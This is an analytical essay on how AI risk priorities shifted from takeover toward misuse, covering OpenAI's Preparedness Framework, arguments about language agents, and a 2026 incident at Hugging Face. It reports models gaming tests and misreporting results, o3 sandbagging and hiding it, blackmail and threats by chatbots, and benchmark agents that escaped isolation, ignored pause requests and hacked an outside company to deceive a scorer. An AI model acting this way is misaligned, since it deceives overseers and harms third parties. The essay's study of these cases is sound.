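- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- net new, so that people couldn't already do it with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that the harm is either immediate or impossible to undo.

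A biological attack carried out with a model's help can meet all five criteria. Gradual disempowerment would not easily meet them, because it happens slowly and depends on how a whole society uses AI, which testing a single model can't show. A sudden takeover would be severe, new and irreversible, but it's hard to test for anything except its components. OpenAI thought automated AI research qualified, because the danger is distinct and has its own tests.

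None of the criteria concerns how soon a capability will arrive or how well current agents work. Mowshowitz traces the last one to Meta, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework helped shape the list, so that criterion did not come from OpenAI's experience with its own models. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the tracked categories as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". A danger that a company has studied for years will meet that description more easily than one it has neglected, regardless of which is more important. Emphasis can therefore sustain itself, because spending on tests makes a threat measurable, which attracts more spending.

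The treatment of nuclear weapons shows how much measurement matters. OpenAI moved them to the research list in the same revision, explaining that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that materials are hard to get and that nobody can fully study the question outside a classified setting. This explanation is partly a claim that the danger is small and partly a claim about what OpenAI can find out.

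### Why OpenAI demoted autonomy

OpenAI removed nuclear weapons, persuasion and autonomy from its main list of risks on the same day. The weakness of AI agents could explain only the removal of autonomy. Persuasion requires little agency, and language models were already good at it. OpenAI said that many of the risks from persuasion need solutions from society as a whole and don't fit the definition of severe harm. The simplest explanation for all three removals is that the company had adopted stricter conditions for inclusion.

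The timing also counts against weak agency as the cause. OpenAI made autonomy a main category in 2023, when the best model had even odds of success only on tasks of a few minutes. It demoted autonomy in April 2025, when the best models could manage tasks of about an hour. In the same document, it called its systems "increasingly agentic" and expected them soon to be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. If OpenAI had stopped worrying about autonomy because agents were weak, it would have given the category more priority as they improved.

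The weakness of early agents also didn't stop evaluators from testing for replication. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the evaluators who later became METR tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources, and found that it couldn't do so effectively. They ran the test when language models were at their least capable as agents because they wanted to know before the ability arrived. Repeated failures may have made such tests seem less urgent by 2025, but nothing in OpenAI's stated reasons indicates this.

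OpenAI said it demoted the category because the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication were "not yet sufficiently mature", and didn't give weak agency as the reason. Elsewhere, the framework does treat weak agency as a reason to consider a particular model safe. When OpenAI has to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, one argument it accepts is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. The company also wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release, but it meant limitations in every tracked area, including biology and cybersecurity, which stayed on the list.

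Mowshowitz thinks that is plainly false. He points out that autonomy was improving quickly, and that results on a new benchmark, RepliBench, suggested models were close to being able to replicate themselves. His deeper objection is that OpenAI now defends only against dangers whose path to harm it can lay out in advance. He considers that approach "doomed", above all for autonomous systems, because a capable opponent will find a path nobody wrote down. The 2023 framework had committed the company to look for "unknown unknowns", dangers not yet on any list, and he noticed that this explicit commitment was gone.

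He applies the same reasoning to persuasion. OpenAI's criteria exclude harms that people can put right afterwards, but a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince people that nothing needed putting right, and might persuade other AI systems too. Whether a harm can be reversed in theory then matters less than whether anyone would still want to reverse it.

RepliBench doesn't quite refute OpenAI, because OpenAI's standard is that a test should track the potential for severe harm, and a benchmark of self-copying shows only that a model can copy itself. It doesn't show what the copies would do next, which is the part OpenAI called immature. More work on threat models could fill that gap, and OpenAI put such work on its second list. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest on this point. It is reasonable to require a specific, measurable path to harm before halting a release, but not before watching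 a new kind of danger closely, since the first clear example of that path may be an accident.

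## The case that weak agency was good evidence against the takeover scenario

Some philosophers thought the kind of AI that had arrived was a good reason to worry less about takeover, though OpenAI didn't cite weak agents when it demoted autonomy. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described a machine that pursues goals and has no particular reason to share human values. The first AI systems with broad abilities weren't agents by default, and Ord guessed in his 2024 lecture that they had read more academic ethics than he had. If engineers build a different kind of machine from the one a theory describes, people should trust the theory's predictions less, but it is harder to say how much less and which predictions this applies to.

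### A safer route that nobody chose

In his lecture, Ord also uses climate change to show that a risk estimate can fall for two reasons. People can reduce the danger, as they did by keeping emissions below the worst projections, or they can discover that it was smaller than they had feared. Climate scientists used to think that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and they have since narrowed that range to 2.5 to 4°C. The climate's sensitivity stayed the same, but scientists learned that extreme warming was less likely than they had thought.

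The arrival of language models was a discovery of this kind. AI companies turned to text prediction because it was the easiest way to make AI general, not because it was safe. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord called the imitation of human reasoning and the lack of built-in agency "real gifts", though he also described how reinforcement learning was making models harder to control.

Capable AI that wasn't an agent seemed to give people new options. Ord suggested in the lecture that the first companies to build human-level AI might build a version that isn't an agent and use it to work out how to make agents safe. Governments might also ban advanced agents and still get most of the benefits of AI. Neither option would have been possible with a system like AlphaGo, which only pursues a win.

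But somebody has to take those options, and a company that sells an adviser has a reason to turn it into an agent, since customers will pay more for finished work than for suggestions. Ord also explains in his lecture why AI companies were badly placed to resist. Language models need so much computing power that a nonprofit can no longer afford to develop the best ones, so the companies came to depend on corporate partners who wanted products quickly. In 2023, Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to challenge Google's search business. Language models had made AI less agentic, but they also helped start a race to make it more capable.

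Ord called the effects of the shift to language models "quite mixed". He counted the race as bad and better governance as good, and saw no clear increase or decrease in the total risk from AI. In 2020 he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next century. He didn't replace that number in 2024, and said none of his estimates had moved very far.

### Later or less dangerous

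Someone who learns that current AI can't finish long tasks might conclude that dangerous agents will arrive later, and perhaps also that they will be less dangerous when they arrive. People often merge these two conclusions, but their consequences differ, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose a government adviser thinks there is a 40% chance that agents capable of a takeover will arrive within five years, and a 10% chance that they will cause a catastrophe if they arrive. She therefore estimates the takeover risk at 4%. She puts the misuse risk at 2%, so she ranks takeover first. Then chatbots turn out to be poor agents, and she lowers the chance that capable agents will arrive in time from 40% to 10%. Her estimate of the takeover risk falls to 1%, and she now ranks misuse first, although she has learned nothing new about misuse.

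She still thinks there is a 90% chance that such agents will arrive eventually, so her estimate of the takeover risk over the whole future is still 9%, as it was before she saw the chatbots. It falls to 4.5% only if she comes to believe that the agents, once they exist, are half as likely to cause a catastrophe as she had thought.

| What the adviser concludes | Takeover, next five years | Misuse, next five years | Takeover, whole future |
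|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 4% | 2% | 9% |
| Agents will come later | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Agents will be half as dangerous | 2% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Both | 0.5% | 2% | 4.5% |

If she concludes only that agents will come later, she has a good reason to spend most of the next five years' testing budget on misuse, but no reason to think that the worry about takeover was mistaken. She also can't compare the 2% for misuse with the 9% for takeover, because the 2% covers only five years and misuse won't stop then. At a steady 2% every five years, the risk would reach almost 10% in 25 years.

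The table doesn't account for how the delay might affect the danger, which could rise or fall depending on whether people spend the extra years on racing or on safety research.

The fact that chatbots were poor agents is evidence only that dangerous agents will come later. The other arguments are that language models understand human values, that agents built from them write down their plans, and that they don't behave like the machines in the classical arguments. If these arguments are right, capable agents will be less dangerous whenever they arrive. Ord's suggestion that progress may slow near the human level supports both conclusions, because superhuman agents would come later and people would have more time to correct the weaker ones.

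### Goals written in plain English

In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the most ambitious argument that agents would be less dangerous. They expected people to build capable agents out of language models, so their argument didn't depend on agents staying weak. They thought this was the safest kind of agent to build.

They define a language agent as a language model connected to files that hold its goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary language. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents. A program records what each character sees, and the model picks out the memories that matter, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One character, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day persuading people to vote for him, and anyone can read his goal and plans in his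 files.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design greatly reduces three problems with reinforcement learning. One is reward hacking. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the red brick over. Researchers can instead tell a language agent to put one brick on the other, and its model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

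A system can also learn the wrong goal from the right reward. In one experiment, a system learned to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When researchers moved it to a world with many keys and few chests, it pursued keys as a goal in themselves. Unlike that system, a language model has learned from text that keys are for opening things.

The remaining problem is that people can't see why a neural network does what it does. This is also true of the model inside a language agent, but the agent writes its reasons in files that people can read, and a weaker AI system could check those files for plans to gain power.

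To estimate how much this matters, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from figures that Carlsmith published in 2021. These assume that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, already exists. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than similarly capable unsafe ones, and a 65% chance that some systems would then meet situations that led them to seek power. He gave a 40% chance that this would grow until it permanently disempowered humanity, and a 95% chance that the result would count as an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these come to

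0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%.

In their bolder example, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide both 40% figures by ten and halve the 65%, which brings the total to 0.05%. In a more modest one, they halve both 40% figures and cut the 65% by a quarter, which gives 1.9%. None of the reduction comes from delay, because the calculation starts when general AI already exists.

The bolder figure is much too confident, because all three cuts depend largely on the same assumption. If the written goals and plans don't control what the agent does, then the agent isn't easier to direct, it doesn't seek power less often, and nobody can catch it by reading its files. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the argument works and would otherwise accept the original 10%. Her estimate should be

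0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 2%.

Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If she is only 50% sure the argument is right, she gets about 5%. That is roughly the halving in the adviser's table, and it is still a large reduction for one argument about software design.

### Where the agency comes from

Even if people can read a language agent's files, the model that writes them might have aims of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model that is asked to help organise a Valentine's Day party and secretly writes a plan for its own ends. They think this would be very difficult, because the model gets prompts from hundreds of thousands of users and forgets each one afterwards. It would have to recognise that a prompt came from an agent that could act in the world, work out how to steer that agent, and store its plan where it could find it again but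 people couldn't.

This is a good answer for the models of 2023. But in the comments on their essay, a reader objected that companies would train special versions of their models to act as agents. Such a model wouldn't have to guess that it was running an agent, because it would have been trained to run one. The training could also leave it with aims that don't appear in any file. One of the authors replied that this would be a different design, and that their argument concerned only language agents of the Smallville kind.

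That reply protects the argument but weakens the conclusion, because their estimate of the risk also depends on companies choosing the safer design. They expected companies to do so because language agents were more capable than the alternatives, easier to use, and easier for customers to understand. But they acknowledged that if reinforcement learning produced better agents, developers would have an incentive to invest in it. Developers have since used it to train the language models that agents run on, so a modern agent may have readable files and also a model that was rewarded during training for succeeding at tasks.

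It therefore matters whether the agency comes from the scaffold or the model. If the scaffold holds the goal and prompts the model with a limited question at each step, the system is easy to audit. People can read everything that passes between the parts and change the goal by editing a line of text. If developers instead reward the model for completing whole tasks, they strengthen whatever in the model leads to success, and they may not know what that is because they judge the model only by its results.

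A developer who wanted to keep agents readable could train the model to give honest, useful answers to small questions and leave long-range planning to the program. However, in AI research, systems that use large amounts of computing power to learn their own structure have repeatedly beaten systems that people structured by hand. Readable designs can use more computing power too, and developers might accept a somewhat worse agent that they could check. But a company in a race would have to accept a worse agent while its competitors might not.

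### Whether the written plan is the real one

Even a plan that looks honest may leave out what produced the behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who put hints toward a particular answer in their prompts. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes gave the suggested answer and wrote out reasoning that supported it, without mentioning the hint. Someone who read only the reasoning would have misunderstood why the model gave that answer.

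Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't very worried about this result, because they couldn't reproduce it with GPT-4 and thought nobody would give a language agent biased prompts. The second reason is weak, because an agent that reads emails and web pages constantly encounters text from people who want to influence it. Failing to reproduce one kind of misleading explanation also doesn't show that a model's explanations are generally complete.

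Readable reasoning is useful even when it's incomplete. If a model has to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, a complicated scheme is harder to hide than a small bias. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord considers it an extraordinary and unexpected advantage that AI systems reason in human language. He thinks AI companies seem reluctant to train this away. He also thinks that making the reasoning unreadable in exchange for a meaningful gain in capability could be among the most harmful research ever conducted.

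So the readable plans of 2023 were not just a passing feature of weak systems. But their safety value depends on whether developers continue to protect them and whether the plans remain a reasonable guide to what the agents do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat both conditions as nearly settled in their bolder estimate.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

The argument from human values has a similar weakness, which Ord recognised when he said that the challenge had become making the systems care. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite the example of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions. When someone asked it how to steal without getting caught, it explained how. It had surely read many times that stealing is wrong, but it seemed to have learned to be helpful even when the request was harmful.

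Training text also contains plenty of bad behaviour for models to imitate. Microsoft's Bing Chat, in its Sydney persona, threatened to take revenge on a journalist and to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ord thinks it was simulating a character who would seek revenge, rather than seeking revenge itself. That makes the incident less sinister, but it also shows that a model that can describe kindness can play a villain just as fluently. An agent that acted out such a character competently could do real harm even if it had no desires of its own.

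Knowing what people value can even help a system mislead them. A Go-playing system can't flatter anyone, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a study which found that models trained on human approval tend to change their answers depending on what they expect the user to think.

Still, a language model's knowledge makes it much easier for developers to specify the behaviour they want. They can describe it in a sentence and train the model to match that description, because the model already represents most of the concepts involved. This reduces the danger only to the extent that training also gets the model to act on those concepts, including in situations the developers didn't foresee.

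### Machines that don't maximise

In their 2025 AI Frontiers essay, Goldstein and Peter Salib argue from how models behave rather than how agents are built. In the classical arguments, they write, an AI system's final goal is something like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. But a system that learns by imitating people doesn't draw its goals at random. Language models seem in conversation to have roughly human-like goals, and Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a current model obsessively recounting its paperclips. Language models also became very good at reasoning without showing any sign of becoming maximisers.

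The absence of even small symptoms of maximising is some evidence that these models aren't maximisers. A defender of the classical arguments can reply that nobody should expect the dangerous behaviour yet, because a weak system can't turn the planet into a counting machine and a clever one with hostile aims would behave well until it was strong. This reply is only partly convincing, because a weak maximiser could still recheck its count a thousand times when once would do, and it would have no reason to hide a habit that seemed harmless. The missing symptoms are much weaker evidence about future systems with different training, and Salib and Goldstein warn that reasoning models may drift away from human-like goals.

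One answer to that warning is that the classical picture was wrong about reinforcement learning too. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* says that an early mistake by Bostrom led researchers to assume that systems trained with rewards would try to maximise reward, and that its author spent thousands of hours on misdirected work as a result. Rewards can shape a system's habits without making it seek rewards. But the system that collected useless keys wasn't seeking rewards either, and it still had a goal its designers never intended. If this answer is right, it removes the argument that trained agents must be maximisers, but leaves open what goals they will have instead.

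Human-like goals would not make an agent safe either. The AI Frontiers essay points out that people are a catastrophic danger to one another, partly because they compete for scarce resources. Humans and capable AI systems might also compete, with each side acting on what it expected from the other. Salib and Goldstein propose giving sufficiently capable systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that they would have more to gain from cooperation. The essay supports only a limited claim that human-like agents are less dangerous. One route to catastrophe looks less likely, but ordinary conflict remains possible.

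### What a delay is worth

Someone who rejects all these arguments about danger can still believe that dangerous agents will come later. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that his median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to is 2038. But his 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred, and he said he was very worried about the short end. Current weaknesses are a poor guide to where in that range the date will fall. Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and completely reversed his view two months later.

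If takeover-capable agents are less dangerous than people thought, it makes sense to spend less on preventing a takeover, but if they are only further away, it may make sense to spend the money differently. Treaties, research fields and government careers take years to build, so they are worth more when there is time to finish them. Wiblin gives Ord's rough estimate that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value because powerful AI could arrive first. Even after the larger loss, a project with ten times the impact of a quick one would still be worth five times as much. An adviser who expected a long delay could therefore move this year's testing budget to misuse risks while starting more long-term work on preventing a takeover.

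## The case that the change followed a temporary weakness

In 2023, language models weren't agents by default, and agents built from them could keep their plans in plain English. One can argue that neither fact justified paying less attention to takeover, because neither would last. Developers would build agents as soon as they could, and would train them by rewarding results. If so, people who turned from takeover to misuse wrongly treated temporary conditions as permanent.

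### Why advisers become agents

The economic part of this case is older than ChatGPT. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a program calculates which action scores best and shows the result to a person. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action, a step Karnofsky thought programmers could simply leave out. He expected this "tool AI" to be the normal form of advanced AI and much safer than an agent.

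The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that competition would push people toward agents. A driver who asks for directions wants to reach her destination without driving there. Relying on a person to carry out a program's advice is also slow. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, even a program that took no time at all could only double the overall speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human partners at first chose most of the moves and later picked from the programs' suggestions. From about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as misclicks.

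Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. So far this has mostly proved correct. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. In some places, such as Anthropic's internal platform, humans now rarely check the agents.

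Gwern also claimed that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that acts can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo learned to play like a professional by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. A robot arm can't learn to grip from a record of random movements, since almost none of them end in a grip.

This claim has held up less well. Language models got their breadth from predicting a fixed collection of text, which is close to Gwern's idea of a tool. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord explains that this worked so well because a text predictor gets a correction at every word, while a Go system gets feedback only after a whole game. But Gwern had also called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Companies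 ended up with roughly that division, training models on text to give them knowledge and then using rewards to teach them to act.

None of this shows that agents would be dangerous. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also expected agents to win in the market, but they thought the kind that won would be safe. The dispute is therefore mostly about how developers train agents.

### What rewards did to the models

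OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT partly with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the replies that people preferred when they compared several. Ord says in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* that this gave the model a little agency, but that it still thought only one move ahead, about what to say next. Later training rewarded models for solving long problems in mathematics and programming. He says that models now often reason in writing about how they will be graded. Some models, when they can see the test cases for a program, write one that passes those cases and does nothing else. Ord finds it "quite sad" that the models have become more like agents again.

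Ord gave two examples of such cheating in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, and in both the model misled the people presenting its work. When OpenAI launched o3, it showed the model solving a picture puzzle in which a row of numbers is the layout of a gear stick. Ord read the published reasoning and found that the model had searched for the puzzle online, reached a page that gave the answer, and then written as if the idea about cars had just occurred to it. In the second example, a company announced that DeepSeek's R1 had made some low-level code much more efficient, by a factor of about 100 in one instance, but someone checked and found that the gains were spurious. Ord thinks that in some cases the model had altered the files that measured efficiency.

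These cases weaken one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main arguments, that a language model would avoid reward hacking because it understands what people mean. R1 presumably understood the difference between speeding up a program and tampering with the timer. But training strengthens a shortcut that earns reward, regardless of what the model knows about what people wanted.

The examples are much weaker evidence of a coming takeover. Each system pursued a score within one task, and nothing suggests that it kept an aim from one task to the next. Ord adds that reinforcement learning has a poor record of producing general skills. DeepMind's early Atari system needed a separately trained agent for each of about 50 games, so abilities learned from rewards may stay narrow.

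Ord also describes tests of o3 by Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, that are closer to the concealment step in the takeover scenario. In some, the model learned that doing too well at a task would prevent its release. It then did badly on purpose, and its reasoning mentioned needing to hide this from the testers. Because the testers had created the incentive, the result shows that the model could deceive them when it had a reason to, but doesn't show that it would have looked for a reason.

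### What Ord took back

Ord had described reassuring changes in AI development in his 2024 lecture. A year later, he told 80,000 Hours that the lecture was "kind of the high water mark" of those changes, and that some had since "gone into reverse a bit". He meant the moves away from reinforcement learning and agents. In 2024 he had also believed that extending the curves of past progress would give a decent idea of what would come when. By 2025 he thought that both very fast progress and a long delay had become more plausible.

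The reversal had technical and commercial causes. In late 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI's next model had disappointed the company despite using ten times as much computing power as GPT-4. Ord believes the reports, though he says others dispute them. With less to gain from more text, companies turned to training models with rewards and letting them reason for longer. They hadn't chosen text prediction for its safety, so there was no particular reason to expect its safety benefits to last.

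But he still thought that training on human writing helped safety a great deal, though he remained unsure whether models act on what they know about ethics. When Wiblin asked whether his estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI had gone up or down, he said he wasn't sure.

One new development, models that perform better by reasoning for longer, may even make a takeover harder, because each use costs more. Ord imagined human-level work costing $10,000 an hour instead of one dollar, with the price then falling over several years. Wiblin pointed out that the first superhuman system might not be able to run enough copies of itself to stage a rebellion, and that researchers could study it in the meantime. This protection would disappear if companies learned to train the results of long reasoning into a cheap model, as DeepMind did with Go. Ord thought the exact Go method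 had perhaps a 10% chance of working for language models, but that something similar had a substantial chance.

### Danger without an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay from 2022, argues that the danger would have remained even if companies had stuck to advisers. It describes a future text model with no wishes, no memory and the equivalent of about ten seconds of thought at a time. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

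The model gives effective answers and has no hidden motive. Trying many ideas at once is an effective way to get paperclips, but the program that does this has a goal and a routine for pursuing it, so it is a simple agent. If the user runs it, it may crash or place a dozen orders. In the worst case, one copy of the model writes code to fix the poor coordination among the copies, other copies improve that code, and the resulting system is far more capable than the model. Banning the model from calling itself wouldn't help much, because it could recommend using a different model. According to the essay, the danger lies in the ability to find very effective plans, many of which involve agents.

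The line between predicting and acting is also somewhat blurry. Next-word prediction can be described as a game in which every word is a move and a correct guess scores a point. A model may also have to work out a scheme in order to predict what a schemer would write next.

In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. The essay grants that this would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the program run. An adviser is therefore safer as long as someone reads and understands each plan, but Gwern expected competition to remove that person.

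The story is less convincing about where such a brilliant plan would come from. Training a model to predict human text pushes it toward answers that a person might have written, and the essay acknowledges that the training did not aim for answers so much better than the training text. A commenter on the Alignment Forum complained that the essay presents an intuition as if it were an argument. In 2023 hobbyists wrote programs much like the one in the story, and these mostly got stuck, as in the essay's milder endings.

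Good advisers might also make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models build up planning ability that the first influential agents could use immediately. Since people will build agents anyway, it suggests speeding up work on agents and slowing work on advisers, so that agents arrive before much of this ability has accumulated. Agents did inherit a lot of knowledge, but their agency improved gradually over several years, which gave researchers plenty of clumsy agents to study.

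### Learning from weak systems

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that studying weak systems can settle much. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the central passages of their book to attack them. In them, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, and that the ideas then have to work on the first try. They also call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. Many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and they think most of those goals would end in disaster if a powerful system pursued them hard.

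Two years earlier, people were already asking when those who had expected agents would change their minds. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, answered that AI at the time wasn't good at long tasks and didn't seem to want much, and that the two go together. Soares defines wanting purely by behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long tasks need this kind of persistence. A system too weak for them will seem to want nothing, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about stronger systems.

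Soares is persuasive about persistence, but his definition of wanting doesn't specify whose goal the system pursues. An agent that gets past every obstacle to finish a customer's tax return wants something in his sense, but it may be safe. A critic in the comments agrees that more powerful systems are more likely to want things but thinks Soares overstates the connection. Soares had given a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing as an example of a long task, and the critic replies that a system could decide what will happen, note it down and then write the hints. The critic also asks for a task that would test the claim, and suspects that Soares will still be writing such posts when AI has made research ten times as fast.

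Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, develop this complaint into a general objection. They have a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection doesn't depend on that interest. They argue that a theory about how training shapes motives should make predictions about existing systems, not just about an unfriendly superintelligence, because otherwise no data could refute it. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or predict that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly.

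The objection is strongest where Yudkowsky and Soares count evidence only when it supports their theory. Their online appendix lists misbehaviour by real models, such as blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as just what the theory predicts. If misbehaviour supports the theory, good behaviour in the same situation has to count against it. Barnett and colleagues also reply that blackmail and cheating are human vices, not alien ones.

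Suppose a reader gives the theory even odds. She thinks a model would resort to blackmail in a certain test with a probability of 40% if the theory is true and 20% if it is false. If the model does so, her confidence should rise to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 67%.

If it doesn't, her confidence should fall to about 43%. But if she expects friendly conversation 98% of the time when the theory is true, because of the training, and 99% of the time when it is false, seeing it should barely change her confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore disregard polite chatbots without contradicting themselves, but they can't also disregard agents that behave well when they could gain from behaving badly.

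Defenders can reply that the theory may be true even though it is hard to test, since no one can observe in advance what a system does once it is able to win. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the theory, but it is also a reason not to be nearly certain of it, and the book's title leaves no room for doubt. A better reply is that parts of the argument led to predictions. Gwern expected tools to become agents, and they did. The book's supplement also holds that AI systems become more driven as training makes them more effective, and cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix tests that didn't work.

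Barnett and colleagues also doubt that the change from "before" to "after" will be sudden. Microsoft would be hard to shut down, yet it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice and correct problems, as they have from GPT-1 to GPT-5. The argument depends on whether some systems will be strong enough to attempt a takeover but too weak to succeed. Clumsy systems that wanted power would sometimes overestimate their chances and get caught, but a system that judged its chances well would wait. In the meantime, engineers would correct only the failures they could see.

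### What 2023 should have taught each side

Chatbots' failure at long tasks was a reason to expect dangerous agents later, as in the example of the government adviser, but not to expect them to be less dangerous. Their understanding of ethics was more informative, since game-playing systems had none. Training can make a model sound caring when it isn't, but a model can't consistently give good answers about what would upset people without some understanding of the subject. Anyone who had thought that giving AI this understanding was a large part of the problem should have become somewhat less worried about takeover.

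Optimists had a reason to change their minds too. People already wanted agents, but the early attempts to turn GPT-4 into one failed because the model wasn't reliable enough. Anyone whose optimism depended on AI remaining an adviser should have given it up then. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reasonably stay optimistic for longer, because their view depended on how developers built agents, and developers didn't use rewards for whole tasks on a large scale until later.

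The pessimists' claim about wanting is also easier to test now that agents can finish long tasks. If Soares is right, and if agents' goals are often not the ones people assigned, agents should increasingly pursue goals nobody gave them as they get better at long tasks. Anthropic's test in a deliberately weakened environment seems to count against this, since its newest model tried to reach outside that environment far less often than Mythos 5 had. But o3 sometimes reasoned that it was being tested and adjusted its behaviour, so a low rate could also come from a model that recognises tests. To tell these explanations apart, developers would have to examine how agents behave when nothing suggests an evaluation, and even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during one.

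## Whether attention returned to takeover as agents improved

By 2026 agents could finish long tasks, so it was possible to test explanations for why attention had moved away from takeover. If people had turned away only because agents were weak, concern about autonomous AI should have risen again as METR's time horizons grew. If they had instead learned something lasting about language models, better agents alone shouldn't have revived that concern. The concern could also have returned without replacing the newer worries about misuse and automated research.

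These predictions overlap more than they seem to. Someone who made a lasting correction can still change their mind when agents misbehave, because misbehaviour is evidence of how dangerous agents are as well as how capable they are. Emphasis is also relative, so misuse can receive a smaller share of it as autonomous AI receives more, even if nobody worries about misuse or spends on it any less.

Dario Amodei's essays are a rough baseline because he wrote about the same dangers several times in 2026. In January, he warned against "doomerism", his word for thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), noticed that Amodei wrote about "autonomy" where others would have written "AI takeover". In June, Amodei put cyber risks first, expected biological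 ones to follow soon, and thought that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind". He ranked autonomy below the other two even though the best models' time horizon had by then grown from about five hours to at least 16, which suggests that his emphasis did not simply follow capability. He moved autonomy up only after July, when AI companies found that their agents had attacked real organisations.

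### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack by launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but some found a way to leave messages for each other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board. In less than a week these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

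The agents were trying to get a passing score. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw, so they set out to deceive it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and it tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. OpenAI's scorer never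 checked how an agent got its answer, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier.

The agents' cooperation surprised the investigators. One agent with a large computing budget gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, because the results might help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets and pressured the reluctant ones. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But agents also ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way.

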